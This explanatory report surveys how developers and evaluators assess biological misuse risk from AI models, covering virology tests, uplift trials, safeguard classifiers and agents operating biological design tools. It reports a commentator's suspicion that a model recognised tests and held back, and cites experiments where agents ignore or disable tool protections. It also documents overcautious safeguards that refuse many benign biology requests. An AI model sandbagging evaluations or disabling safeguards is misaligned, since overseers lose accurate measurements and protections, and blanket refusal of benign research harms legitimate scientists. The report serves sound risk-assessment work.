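# Assessing and reducing biological risk from AI models that do not yet exist

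## The problem of assessing models that do not yet exist

AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities before release. They test for the risk of biological misuse, in which someone uses a model to help make or spread a disease agent on purpose, and build safeguards against it. Tests and safeguards take months to develop, but a new model can follow the last one within weeks, so a test will mostly be used on models that did not exist when it was written. Those models may have abilities that nobody considered when writing the questions.

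The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, came out in April 2025. In autumn 2026 SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, was still using it, alongside an updated version, to test OpenAI's new flagship model. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers got access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and a final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Three weeks is hardly enough to write a new virology test and try it on human experts, so testers mostly have to use tests they already have.

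The rules for acting on the results can be older still. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out what the company will do as dangerous abilities emerge, dates from December 2023. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that this was "well before models approached" their present level in biology and other risky fields. Physical defences take even longer to prepare. In *AI biosecurity*, the blogger Noahpinion argues that planners should therefore ask what AI will be able to do by the time a society-wide defence is ready, though he concedes that some biologists reject his view of the risk.

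Some of these future models may already exist inside AI companies. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report that some unreleased models are said to be far more capable than the public ones. That is hearsay, but an outside test designer has the same problem with a model they cannot access as with one that nobody has trained yet.

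### Models, tests and safeguards

A general-purpose language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code and discuss almost any subject. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) explains that in biology such models can pull together scientific information, help plan an experiment and help find out why it failed.

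An AI agent is a language model with added software that lets it break a goal into tasks, call other programs, check the results and continue. The added software matters to an assessor because it can make the system more capable than the model alone. CRISPR-GPT, an agent for gene editing, helped junior researchers plan and carry out successful experiments.

Biological AI tools learn from protein or genome sequences to predict or design biological entities. AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence. Evo 2, trained on about nine trillion base pairs of DNA, can generate long new stretches of genetic sequence. These tools get less public attention than chatbots, but one survey that Chan and colleagues cite found 1,107 of them in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. Of the 57 advanced tools that the survey examined closely,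 82.5% had at least one open-source component, which others can copy and the developer cannot take back. Researchers at six universities warn that developers often release new biological models without even basic safety assessments, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026).

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, not what it usually does or what harm results. SecureBio tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra, one without biological safeguards and others with the full set that customers would encounter. Getting a fair idea of the model's underlying ability requires the variant without safeguards, while finding out how much help an ordinary user would get requires one with the full set.

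Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. Researchers measure it by comparing a group that has a model with a group that does not. Chan and colleagues describe the results so far as mixed. OpenAI's early study of 100 participants found at most a mild gain from GPT-4, too small to be statistically significant. A randomised study of 153 people found that language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, although novices with models got somewhat further with the intermediate steps. On purely digital tasks, however, a 2026 study found that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with the internet alone. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly, since the studies measured different things.

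A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm, whether inside the model, around it or in the wider world. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sells one underlying model under two names. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is available to all users and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for Mythos, which is more permissive. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, programs that look for high-risk requests and block them. When a biology request is blocked, another model, Opus 5, answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In the wider world, firms that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences.

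### Three kinds of ignorance about a future model

"We don't know what the next model will be able to do" can mean several things, and they call for different remedies.

The mildest kind of unknown is how good future models will be at something models can already do. For example, in October 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that AI would probably need until 2050 to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers. According to Noahpinion, an AI did it within weeks; the blogger thezvi wrote more cautiously of a "claimed" proof. Either way, people already knew that models could prove theorems and which theorem to watch, but not how good the models would become, or when. Skill at virology troubleshooting is the same kind of unknown, because assessors have a suitable test but don't yet know how future models will score on it.

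Known harms that arise by unknown routes are harder to deal with. Suppose a school worries that pupils will hand in essays they did not write. It buys software that compares each essay with text on the internet, and the software works well until pupils start using language models, which write new essays that match nothing online. The school identified the right harm but guarded against only the route it knew about, which was copying existing text.

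In biology, much of the reassurance in past assessments rests on the difficulty of hands-on laboratory work, which requires tacit knowledge that a novice cannot get from reading. A model might lower that barrier by teaching novices better, and tests of troubleshooting advice would detect this. It might also reduce the need for manual skill by running automated equipment itself, which those tests could miss completely. Testers have begun to examine this second possibility. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an evaluation by the firm Sequitur Research, which measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow, with harmless organisms, GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out without further steering. The simulation assumed an advanced and well-resourced facility, so the result would provide little evidence about what someone could do in a garage.

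Abilities that nobody has named are the hardest to assess. Around 2020, researchers found that language models trained to continue a text could pick up a new task, such as unscrambling words, from a few examples typed in by the user. Someone listing tests for these models a few years earlier would have had little reason to include one for that ability. In a passage that Turner reproduces, OpenAI acknowledges the problem in biology, suggesting that scientific creativity could lead to threatening lines of research "that are hard to anticipate". It responded with a test called EUREKA-Bench, in which a model must invent new methods for prediction problems in computational biology and is graded separately on accuracy and novelty. The test is a proxy, so a high score would suggest that surprises are more likely without indicating what they would be.

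Once somebody has described an ability and written a test for it, the remaining question is how much of that ability a model will have. But a laboratory could spend its whole budget on more precise virology questions and learn nothing about a route or an ability that the questions leave out, so a long list of passed tests can be weaker evidence than it looks.

### Two ways an assessment goes out of date

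People may continue to rely on a reassuring assessment after it has stopped being true. This could happen with the randomised laboratory study, which tested novices using the models of mid-2025. Its finding may still hold for the models of late 2026, but the study cannot show that it does. Chan and colleagues report that some researchers already argue that assessments of this type overstate the barrier of tacit knowledge. People can be misled about safeguards in the same way. The developers of Evo 2 left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability. A buyer or regulator who took the removal of hazardous data as a safeguard would have been relying on a description of the original model.

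The opposite failure is a warning threshold that keeps triggering after it has stopped being informative. When the Virology Capabilities Test appeared in 2025, its leading model scored 43.8%, against 22.1% for virologists answering questions within their own specialisms, which was a striking result at the time. By November 2026, SecureBio had reported that GPT-6.2 Astra far exceeded the median expert on all its knowledge tests but, in the same summary, that the model showed no distinct step change in biological capability. A rule that raised concern whenever a model outscored experts would have triggered for both models, so it would not have helped a decision-maker tell them apart.

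Developers accept some false alarms from safeguards partly because they know little about a new model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it wanted to release the model quickly as well as safely, so it set the safeguards conservatively. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they would sometimes catch innocent users but would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. If the triggers fall mainly on biologists, the rate for biologists could be much higher than that average. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. If the looser version protects about as well, most of what the original version blocked did not need blocking. Biology blocks fell by roughly another 40% between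 Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and Anthropic says robustness did not decline. Fable still blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security.

SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark has 542 prompts, ranging from benign biology to the narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model answered about 37% of the benign prompts until early November, when the figure jumped to 57%. Even after the increase, the model turned away a large share of the questions that SecureBio thinks everyone should be able to ask.

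Both failures can do serious harm in biology because medicine and misuse draw on the same knowledge. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used protein language models to predict which variants of the virus would escape immunity and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. People designing vaccines and people designing weapons both want to know what the immune system will miss. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes Astra as the best model in the world for scientists, and the abilities that make it useful to them are hard to separate from the reasons for restricting it. A developer also cannot simply look at who is asking. Bettelheim and Owens describe five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September 2026, in which people used its models in ways that could have supported biological weapons development. Two involved research that makes dangerous viruses more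 dangerous in order to study them, which legitimate laboratories also do, and the company admitted that intent is difficult to determine.

False reassurance could do more harm than false alarms. It might do no damage for years and then contribute to an epidemic that nobody can reverse. False alarms do a little harm every day by delaying experiments and leading researchers to abandon questions. They plausibly weaken security too, since a researcher whom one model keeps refusing can switch to an open-source tool with no safeguards. It seems reasonable to tolerate many false alarms to avoid one catastrophe, but that doesn't mean any number is tolerable.

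### How developers classified their models in late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026 and rated its biological and chemical capability High, one level below Critical, the top of its framework, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 High. In the GPT-6.2 system card, the safety report for the release, OpenAI wrote that it was beginning to prepare for a model that reaches Critical. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, it judged that the model had reached CB-1, meaning that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had not reached CB-2, which requires a model to stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity limits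 the development of new weapons. Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, had not reached CB-2.

These classifications depend on judgement more than their labels suggest. The outside testers of GPT-6.2 Astra disagreed. On thezvi's reading of the system card, Sequitur Research found large improvements where SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses, and two invited experts thought the model was weak at coming up with new threats. He suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back. This is a guess, although OpenAI did report more signs of such recognition than in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had also not yet decided what score on the simulated laboratory evaluation would be concerning. Anthropic's second threshold, CB-2, raises the same difficulty. Graders estimated that it would take 15 working days to reproduce, without Mythos 5.2, what expert teams had produced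 with its help, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed that this fell short of CB-2, but asked how many more days would have been enough.

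## Assessing a model, a class of models, or a route to harm

OpenAI's High rating for GPT-6.2 and Anthropic's CB-1 judgement on Mythos 5.1 each apply to one named model. Such an assessment can be exact because testers can examine the model itself. But it becomes outdated when the developer releases a successor, and can become outdated sooner if someone retrains the model or connects it to new software.

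An assessment can cover a class of models that share a function, such as tools that predict the effects of mutations, rather than a single model. Assessors can then apply what they learn to new models in the class. An assessment can also cover a route to harm, meaning the steps an actor must complete, in order, to carry out a biological attack. Assessors can describe the route without mentioning any model, so a new release doesn't make the description wrong.

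Long before language models existed, biosecurity officials had to make a similar choice about whether to regulate dangerous organisms by name or by what people do with them.

### Lists of organisms and rules about experiments

The United States regulates dangerous pathogens and toxins partly through its select agent list, which includes the Lassa virus. Laboratories need government approval to hold anything on the list. The rule is easy to apply because an inspector can read the labels in a laboratory's freezer and check whether the laboratory has approval.

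But a list covers only what someone has already judged dangerous. In 2025, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues pointed out in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that modern biotechnology often uses parts of organisms to give other organisms new traits, so a dangerous result may involve nothing on a list. Citing a 2006 US National Academies report, they also warned that lists can create an unwarranted sense of security, which may lead people to stop looking for new threats.

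The alternative is to regulate by function. In 2004 a National Academies committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink described seven kinds of "experiments of concern" that should be reviewed before anyone carries them out, including those that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a pathogen spread. In 2018 the National Academies produced a framework for synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological parts and organisms. It ranks capabilities, such as re-creating a known virus, instead of organisms. Assessors consider how usable the technology is, how well the result would work as a weapon, what an attacker would need, and how well society could prevent or respond to an attack.

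Rules of this type are harder to apply because the reviewer has to make a prediction. Suppose a scientist wants to alter an animal virus to learn what determines which species it infects. Nobody knows beforehand whether the altered virus will be more dangerous, so two sensible reviewers could disagree about whether the experiment needs special oversight, even though they would agree about whether the virus is on a list. A 2024 US policy gave top priority to experiments that could increase a pathogen's pandemic potential, whatever organism the researchers started with, so reviewers had to estimate that potential before anyone could measure it.

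Pannu and colleagues would keep lists for controlling access to whole organisms, where police and export officials need a clear line. For AI models, they recommend testing capabilities. This division seems right, because a model that has learned general patterns in proteins may be able to help with organisms that nobody thought to list.

### Assessing what biological tools can do

Pannu and colleagues apply the older rules to AI by starting with the categories of risky research that scientists and policymakers have already identified. For each category, they ask what an AI model would have to do to make that research easier. They then give priority to capabilities that could contribute to pandemics in people, animals or plants, because a transmissible disease can keep spreading, while a toxin's harm is self-limiting.

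Next, evaluators turn each capability into a test that suits the type of model. A language model can answer a bank of questions, but a model trained only on genomes needs a computational task. The biosecurity evaluation of Evo 2, for example, reused ProteinGym, a benchmark of performance on proteins. Finally, the developer decides in advance what result would be unacceptable and how it would respond.

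Some of these capabilities are difficult to test safely. Researchers currently have to make a newly designed protein or genetic sequence to find out whether it works, and making a dangerous one risks an accident. The US government has asked for harmless stand-ins, but tests on a stand-in are informative only if success with it predicts success with the dangerous version.

Like a list of pathogens, a list of capabilities will omit anything nobody has thought of, and Pannu and colleagues call theirs illustrative. But it should go out of date more slowly, because there are more pathogens than ways for a pathogen to become more dangerous. It can also include capabilities that models don't yet have. When Pannu and colleagues published their list, researchers had fully demonstrated only one of the AI capabilities it gives as examples, the design of viral variants that evade immunity.

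Assessors who sort tools by function can also err by relying on the function the developer intended. Chan and colleagues describe a drug discovery model that researchers repurposed within hours to propose tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. An assessor who had classified the model only as a medical tool would have missed this risk.

In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, Smith, Rose and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, advise the UK government against starting with tests. One of their reasons is that biological tools differ greatly from each other. A test of whether a protein-design tool can design new toxins is useless for a tool that assembles genomes, and running either tool takes specialist skill.

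It is also hard to know which tools to test. A few companies build the leading chatbots, but the leading biological tools come from many universities and firms. The best tools also don't always need much computing power. A 2023 US order, since revoked, required developers of biological sequence models to report to the government if training used more than 10²³ operations. Training AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10²¹, roughly a thirtieth of that. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* treats it as an open question how well computing power predicts what such tools can do.

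A test can itself be a hazard. If it requires a tool to do a task that a weapons developer would need to do, whoever writes the test has to work out how to do that task, and the answer could leak.

Smith and colleagues would instead begin with published research and conversations with experts, which can cover many categories of tool with few resources. If a category looks risky and these sources don't settle the matter, specialists would probe some of its tools directly (red teaming). Their findings could then become automated tests for later tools. If one of those tests gave a worrying result, the specialists would go back and investigate related abilities.

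Reviewing published research is a sensible way to search a large field on a small budget, but a review usually comes too late to influence a tool's release. Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to assess models before release, while safety and security measures are still possible. Reviewers may also find little about misuse in the literature, because developers mostly write about what they built their tools to do. A reasonable compromise would be to use reviews to find the risky categories, then require pre-release tests only for new tools in those categories.

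CLTR and RAND Europe put the first half of this into practice in 2025 with their Global Risk Index. According to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), the team first defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, vaccine design and laboratory automation. It then found 1,131 tools (Chan and colleagues give 1,107 for the same survey) and chose 57 state-of-the-art ones. It looked at when and where these were released and which stages of a biological attack they could affect. It also assessed each tool's misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability, and gave it a composite score.

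RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 AI biological tools Red (high concern) and 15 Amber (needing case-by-case follow-up). The other 29 required no immediate action. Eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open source. Chan and colleagues add that the survey found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility, so developers do not appear to have restricted the more dangerous tools more tightly.

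Although the Index organises tools by class, its colour ratings apply to named tools and will go out of date as those tools do. Most of the 57 tools had come out in the 18 months before the research, so a shortlist drawn up 18 months later might look very different. RAND is building an observatory that would update the ratings continuously. It plans to have software search for new tools, a language model screen their technical descriptions, and experts review the ones that matter most. The eight categories should outlast the ratings, but they may not last very long. Zakaria warns that the boundaries between biological tools and general AI are blurring and that fixed categories miss risks at those boundaries.

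### Describing the route to harm

A description of a route to harm sets out what an attacker must achieve without specifying the tools they use. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes a simplified map of the pathways to biological harm that marks the transition from planning to physical work. Its proposed safeguards are meant to apply whether or not the attacker has help from AI.

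People who disagree about the size of the risk can still agree that the whole route to harm is worth studying. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the evidence at the time did not support the popular concerns. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued the opposite in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. Yet the first paper recommends analysing every stage, including access to materials, skills and laboratories, and Brent and McKelvey support benchmarks based on a structure of tasks.

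*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) presents a structure of this kind for attacks with bacteria. Developed with the help of ten biosecurity experts, it divides an attack into nine categories, such as acquisition and production, and then into 27 smaller elements. Some elements, such as choosing a target or avoiding discovery, have little to do with biology. Earlier benchmarks mostly ignored these, though an attacker would have to deal with them.

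The same experts then listed the tasks that each element would require and marked them as essential or merely helpful. Ackerman and colleagues told them to choose requirements that would stay the same for at least five years, whatever new technology came out. The resulting list of 117 tasks could serve as a blueprint, so the researchers give the full version only to people they have vetted.

Finally, seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask while working on these tasks. The non-experts were included to imitate attackers who don't know the right vocabulary. The researchers removed questions that were unclear, duplicated, easy to answer without AI, or relevant to terrorism in general, which left 1,361. Later stages of the project turn these questions into prompts for language models and check which prompts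 are informative.

Sorting questions by task can reveal dangers that a total score hides. In an example adapted from Ackerman and colleagues, one model answers 40 out of 100 questions correctly and another answers 50. If the questions cover ten tasks, with ten questions each, the first model may have answered four questions correctly on every task, while the second answered every question correctly on five tasks and none on the rest. An attacker who needed help with one of those five tasks could rely on the second model completely.

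The number of steps a model helps with also matters. Suppose a route has five steps and a would-be attacker has an even chance of completing each one, independently of the others. The chance of completing all five is about 3%. A model that guaranteed success at one step would raise it to about 6%, while a model that raised the chance at every step to 80% would raise it to about 33%. Real attacks are less orderly than this, and Ackerman and colleagues avoided the usual term "biothreat chain" because the steps can loop back and have alternatives.

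The structure should be easy to maintain, because if a new technology changes how people could carry out one task, researchers can revise that branch without changing the others. The experts were instructed to aim for a five-year lifespan, but it is too early to tell whether they succeeded. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody who designs these benchmarks has planned a biological attack, so a real attacker might find a route that the experts missed. The current version does not cover viruses.

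The test is also narrower than the description of the route it is based on. The description could apply to any technology, but the researchers intend the prompts for language models, so evaluators cannot use them to test a protein-design tool. A language model that answers every prompt badly might still help an attacker by operating other software.

### When an agent operates a biological tool

Suppose one assessor judges a protein-design tool acceptable because only specialists can run it, and another judges an AI agent acceptable because it is poor at designing proteins. Both could be right, but a novice who asked the agent to run the tool might get a design that neither assessor expected.

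*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) discusses risks of this type. It is a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop AI. Agents could help people with less expertise use existing tools, which requires no advance in biology. They could also help experts do things that were previously impractical, for example by coordinating several tools in one long project. The Forum describes its concerns as preliminary and bases them largely on conversations with experts. It cites a June 2026 RAND study as evidence that agents can already choose and operate biological tools, so the two publications should not count as independent support for that claim.

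That study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), tested agents based on seven language models. Four were closed, meaning outsiders can use them but not download them, and three were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The researchers first checked whether the agents could choose a suitable tool for a task, either from a list of 53 or with no list. On 32 questions about what tools do, six of the seven agents scored above 80% when they had the list. On 29 questions set in a particular scenario with some potential for harm, many scores were between about 30% and 70%. Refusals account for part of the difference, and the scenario questions may also have been harder.

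The researchers then gave the agents the code for two tools that the Global Risk Index had marked for immediate attention. EVEscape predicts which mutations could help a virus escape antibodies, and ESM3 designs proteins. The tasks were basic, such as reproducing calculations from the paper that introduced EVEscape. Each agent made ten attempts at each version of a task. Many of the agents that agreed to try EVEscape succeeded often, and their failures were frequently single errors in calculation or data handling. Grok 4.3 often abandoned the ESM3 task because it wrongly concluded that the computer was not powerful enough. A human user could probably have corrected this with one message, so the low score may understate what a person and the agent could do together.

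Lee and colleagues expected agents to do better when the instructions contained more biological detail, as instructions from a user who knew more biology would. The extra detail did not reliably help, and on one ESM3 task agents did noticeably worse with it. An assessor therefore cannot assume that an agent will be most useful to the most knowledgeable user.

For EVEscape requests involving the Lassa virus, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 always refused or were stopped by a content filter, though GPT-5.5 sometimes completed the equivalent task for influenza. Lee and colleagues suggest that Lassa's place on the select agent list may partly explain this. If they are right, these safeguards have the same weakness as the list, because they are stricter about a familiar name than about the same function applied to another virus. The open-weight models refused much less often on the tool-selection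 questions. They were about as reliable as the closed models at redesigning a harmless fluorescent protein with ESM3, though that task was too easy to reveal any advantage the closed models might have.

The study shows that agents can often manage the first steps of using a biological tool, but not that they can produce anything dangerous. The researchers never made the proteins or checked whether they would work. They tested agents without human partners, so the results don't measure uplift. They also didn't combine two separately cleared systems, since the Index had already flagged both tools. Chan and colleagues provide some evidence that agents can help with physical work too, describing three experiments in which a language model's instructions successfully directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA.

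Even so, the results are a problem for anyone assessing a named tool, because a verdict on a tool depends on who can use it. If the verdict relies on the tool being difficult to run, another company can make it wrong by releasing a better agent, even though the tool has not changed. The Index's ratings could go out of date in the same way. Zakaria says the risk changes fundamentally when someone connects a biological tool to general-purpose AI. Agents might also help non-experts put together new tools, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and a survey of existing tools would not include those.

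Safeguards are also hard to assess separately. The Frontier Model Forum cites experiments suggesting that agents may ignore or disable protections built into individual tools. Chan and colleagues cite a demonstration that the software around an agent can enable help that the underlying model would otherwise restrict.

Capability tests work better, provided that evaluators apply them to the agent and its tools together. The Frontier Model Forum recommends this, and Pannu and colleagues had earlier complained that none of the small studies available to them examined such combinations. But there are too many combinations to test them all. Seven agents and 57 tools make 399 pairs. If each agent uses two tools, there are 11,172 combinations, and every new agent adds 1,596.

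Knowing the route to harm can narrow what an assessor has to test. The assessor can identify the steps that still stop a novice, find the class of tools that might help with those steps, and test the best available agent with the leading tools in that class. The result will be out of date when a better agent comes out, but if the same steps are still difficult, the assessor can repeat only the final test. Smith and colleagues point out that it is unclear which steps hold weapons developers back the most, and this is the main obstacle to the approach. Until somebody finds out, assessors will have to spread their tests over several steps and may test the most important one too little.

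## Tests aimed at specific biological threats

A threat-specific test measures how well a model can help with one step on a route to harm. These tests are easy to repeat, and assessors can compare their scores across models. But a score is evidence about danger only if several assumptions hold, and some of them become less reliable as models improve.

### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

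Designers of a test for a specific biological threat first judge what stops people from carrying out the threat. In virology, one plausible obstacle for novices is troubleshooting. Experiments often fail, and an experienced virologist knows from practice what to check. A novice who could get the same advice from a model might get past failures that would otherwise end the project.

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) around this kind of knowledge. Ho and Berg (2025) explain in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, that SecureBio wanted practically relevant questions that nobody could answer by searching the internet. Virology experts wrote and reviewed 279 questions, 172 of which need images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. The test leaves out explicitly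 hazardous material, so it covers skills that many legitimate researchers also need.

The format makes it hard to answer correctly by guessing. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker must select all the true ones and none of the false ones. With five statements there are 32 possible combinations, so a random guesser would be right about 3% of the time, compared with 25% on an ordinary question with four options and one right answer.

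Interpreting a score also requires a baseline. Experts who took the test had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The virologists averaged only 22.1%, on questions so specialised that, as Ho and Berg note, they approach the limits of what experts agree on.

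OpenAI's o3 had the leading score in spring 2025, at 43.8%. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. GPT-6 Astra scored about 58% and GPT-6.2 Astra about 61%. SecureBio excluded questions that GPT-6.2 Astra refused to answer when calculating its score.

### When a low score is reassuring

If a new model scores 5% on the VCT, its developer can conclude that the model won't help anyone build a biological weapon only if three premises hold. Troubleshooting must be a bottleneck, where people without the skill usually get stuck. The score must measure troubleshooting skill. And the attacker must have no way to cause the harm without successful troubleshooting.

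Whether a task is a bottleneck depends on biology and on the people attempting it, and neither changes much when a company releases a model. Experts can misjudge which tasks are bottlenecks, but a correct judgment will probably still hold a year later.

The link between a model's score and its skill is less stable. A model might have seen the questions in training or learned to spot true statements from their phrasing. It might also do badly when it has to answer at once but well when it can use software and check its work. Test designers can fix many of these faults by writing new questions or giving the model tools.

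The premise that weakens most as models change is that a model without the tested skill can't help cause the harm. Suppose a later model also scores 5% on the VCT but can run automated laboratory equipment. If an experiment fails, the model doesn't need to work out why, because it can run 50 slightly different versions and keep the one that works. The test would still measure troubleshooting correctly, and troubleshooting would still be hard for novices, but the low score would no longer be a good reason to worry less. Better questions wouldn't fix this, because the model could succeed without the skill they test.

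### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

Testers distinguish scores that "rule out" a dangerous capability from scores that "rule in" one. A rule-out test works like a medical screening test that almost never misses a disease. Patients who test negative can go home, but those who test positive need more tests because many healthy people also test positive.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. The test is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill. A score above 60% is only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and the testers should investigate further.

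The two kinds of result differ because a route to harm has many steps. Failing at an essential step that can't be bypassed stops the whole attack, but an attacker who succeeds at it still has to manage all the others. To show that a model is dangerous, a test would have to cover every step the attacker can't already do and show that a real person could carry them out with the model's help. Questions about a single step can't establish this, however hard they are.

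This is also why a saturated rule-out test no longer reassures anyone but doesn't show that models are dangerous. Suppose there are 100 models, ten of which could help a novice cause harm. All ten pass the test, but so do 80 of the other 90. The ten models that fail can be ruled out as dangerous. Of the 90 that pass, ten are dangerous. That is 11%, barely above the 10% an assessor would have guessed without running the test.

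Anthropic faced this situation in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It introduced stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, without having established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. It said it could no longer clearly rule this out, although it had been able to for every earlier model. Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely justified, although they did not think the tests gave strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. These views are compatible because a company that has promised protections unless it can rule out a danger must apply them once it can no longer do so.

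The report on Claude Opus 4 also described the VCT as saturated because models had passed the expert baseline. Ho and Berg said this was probably a mistake, since the best score then was 43.8% and flawed questions were unlikely to explain all the remaining errors. The disagreement is partly about what the test is for. Once models scored twice as high as virologists, evaluators could no longer use the VCT to rule out expert-level troubleshooting advice. They could still use it to compare models' knowledge, and this remains true with scores at 61%.

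### What AI companies were testing in 2025

Ho and Berg looked at the published biological evaluations of eight AI companies in June 2025. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Meta gave almost no details of its tests. Ho and Berg found no published information about whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had tested their models.

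Three public question sets were the most common, and they differ a lot in how closely they relate to a threat. The reviewers found the VCT the most informative. LAB-Bench measures whether a model would make a useful research assistant. In one part, the model has to find errors that have been introduced into published laboratory instructions. An attacker could look up the correct instructions, so it is unclear which bottleneck this task corresponds to. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The reviewers compared many of its questions to a science quiz, and suggested this may be because its designers wanted it for research on making models forget such knowledge.

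By then, leading models had largely saturated LAB-Bench and WMDP. On most of the public multiple-choice tests the reviewers examined, models mostly scored below human experts in early 2023 and clearly above them two years later. A low score on such a test was good evidence that a model added little risk, but it was very unclear what a high score implied about risk.

Companies also ran private tests, but outsiders could learn little from them. For instance, when Anthropic tested whether AI helps people acquire biological weapons, it set its level of concern at five times the score of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the level would be 125%. That could make sense if the scale went above 100%, but Anthropic did not publish the scale. Some secrecy about dangerous details is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic left out the maximum score.

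None of these tests fully addressed sceptics' two main objections. The first was that laboratory work requires physical skill, which people learn by doing. The second was that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg suspected that people overstate the importance of physical skill, but thought only trials in real laboratories were likely to settle the question.

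### Two trials with novices

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran such a trial in summer 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. They randomly gave 77 of them access to leading language models as well as the internet, and gave the other 76 the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its known genetic sequence.

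Participants received goals but no instructions and no training on the equipment, and they had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, was one of two funders. Both funders commented on the design but had no authority over it.

Models made no visible difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not by a statistically significant margin. The biggest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and did so about six days earlier. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps,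 the model group did better on 21.

Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit, but it makes a tenfold effect hard to believe.

The trial was less sensitive than its size suggests. Hong and colleagues designed it expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks, but fewer did, and outside forecasters were also too optimistic. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. So it doesn't establish that models don't help.

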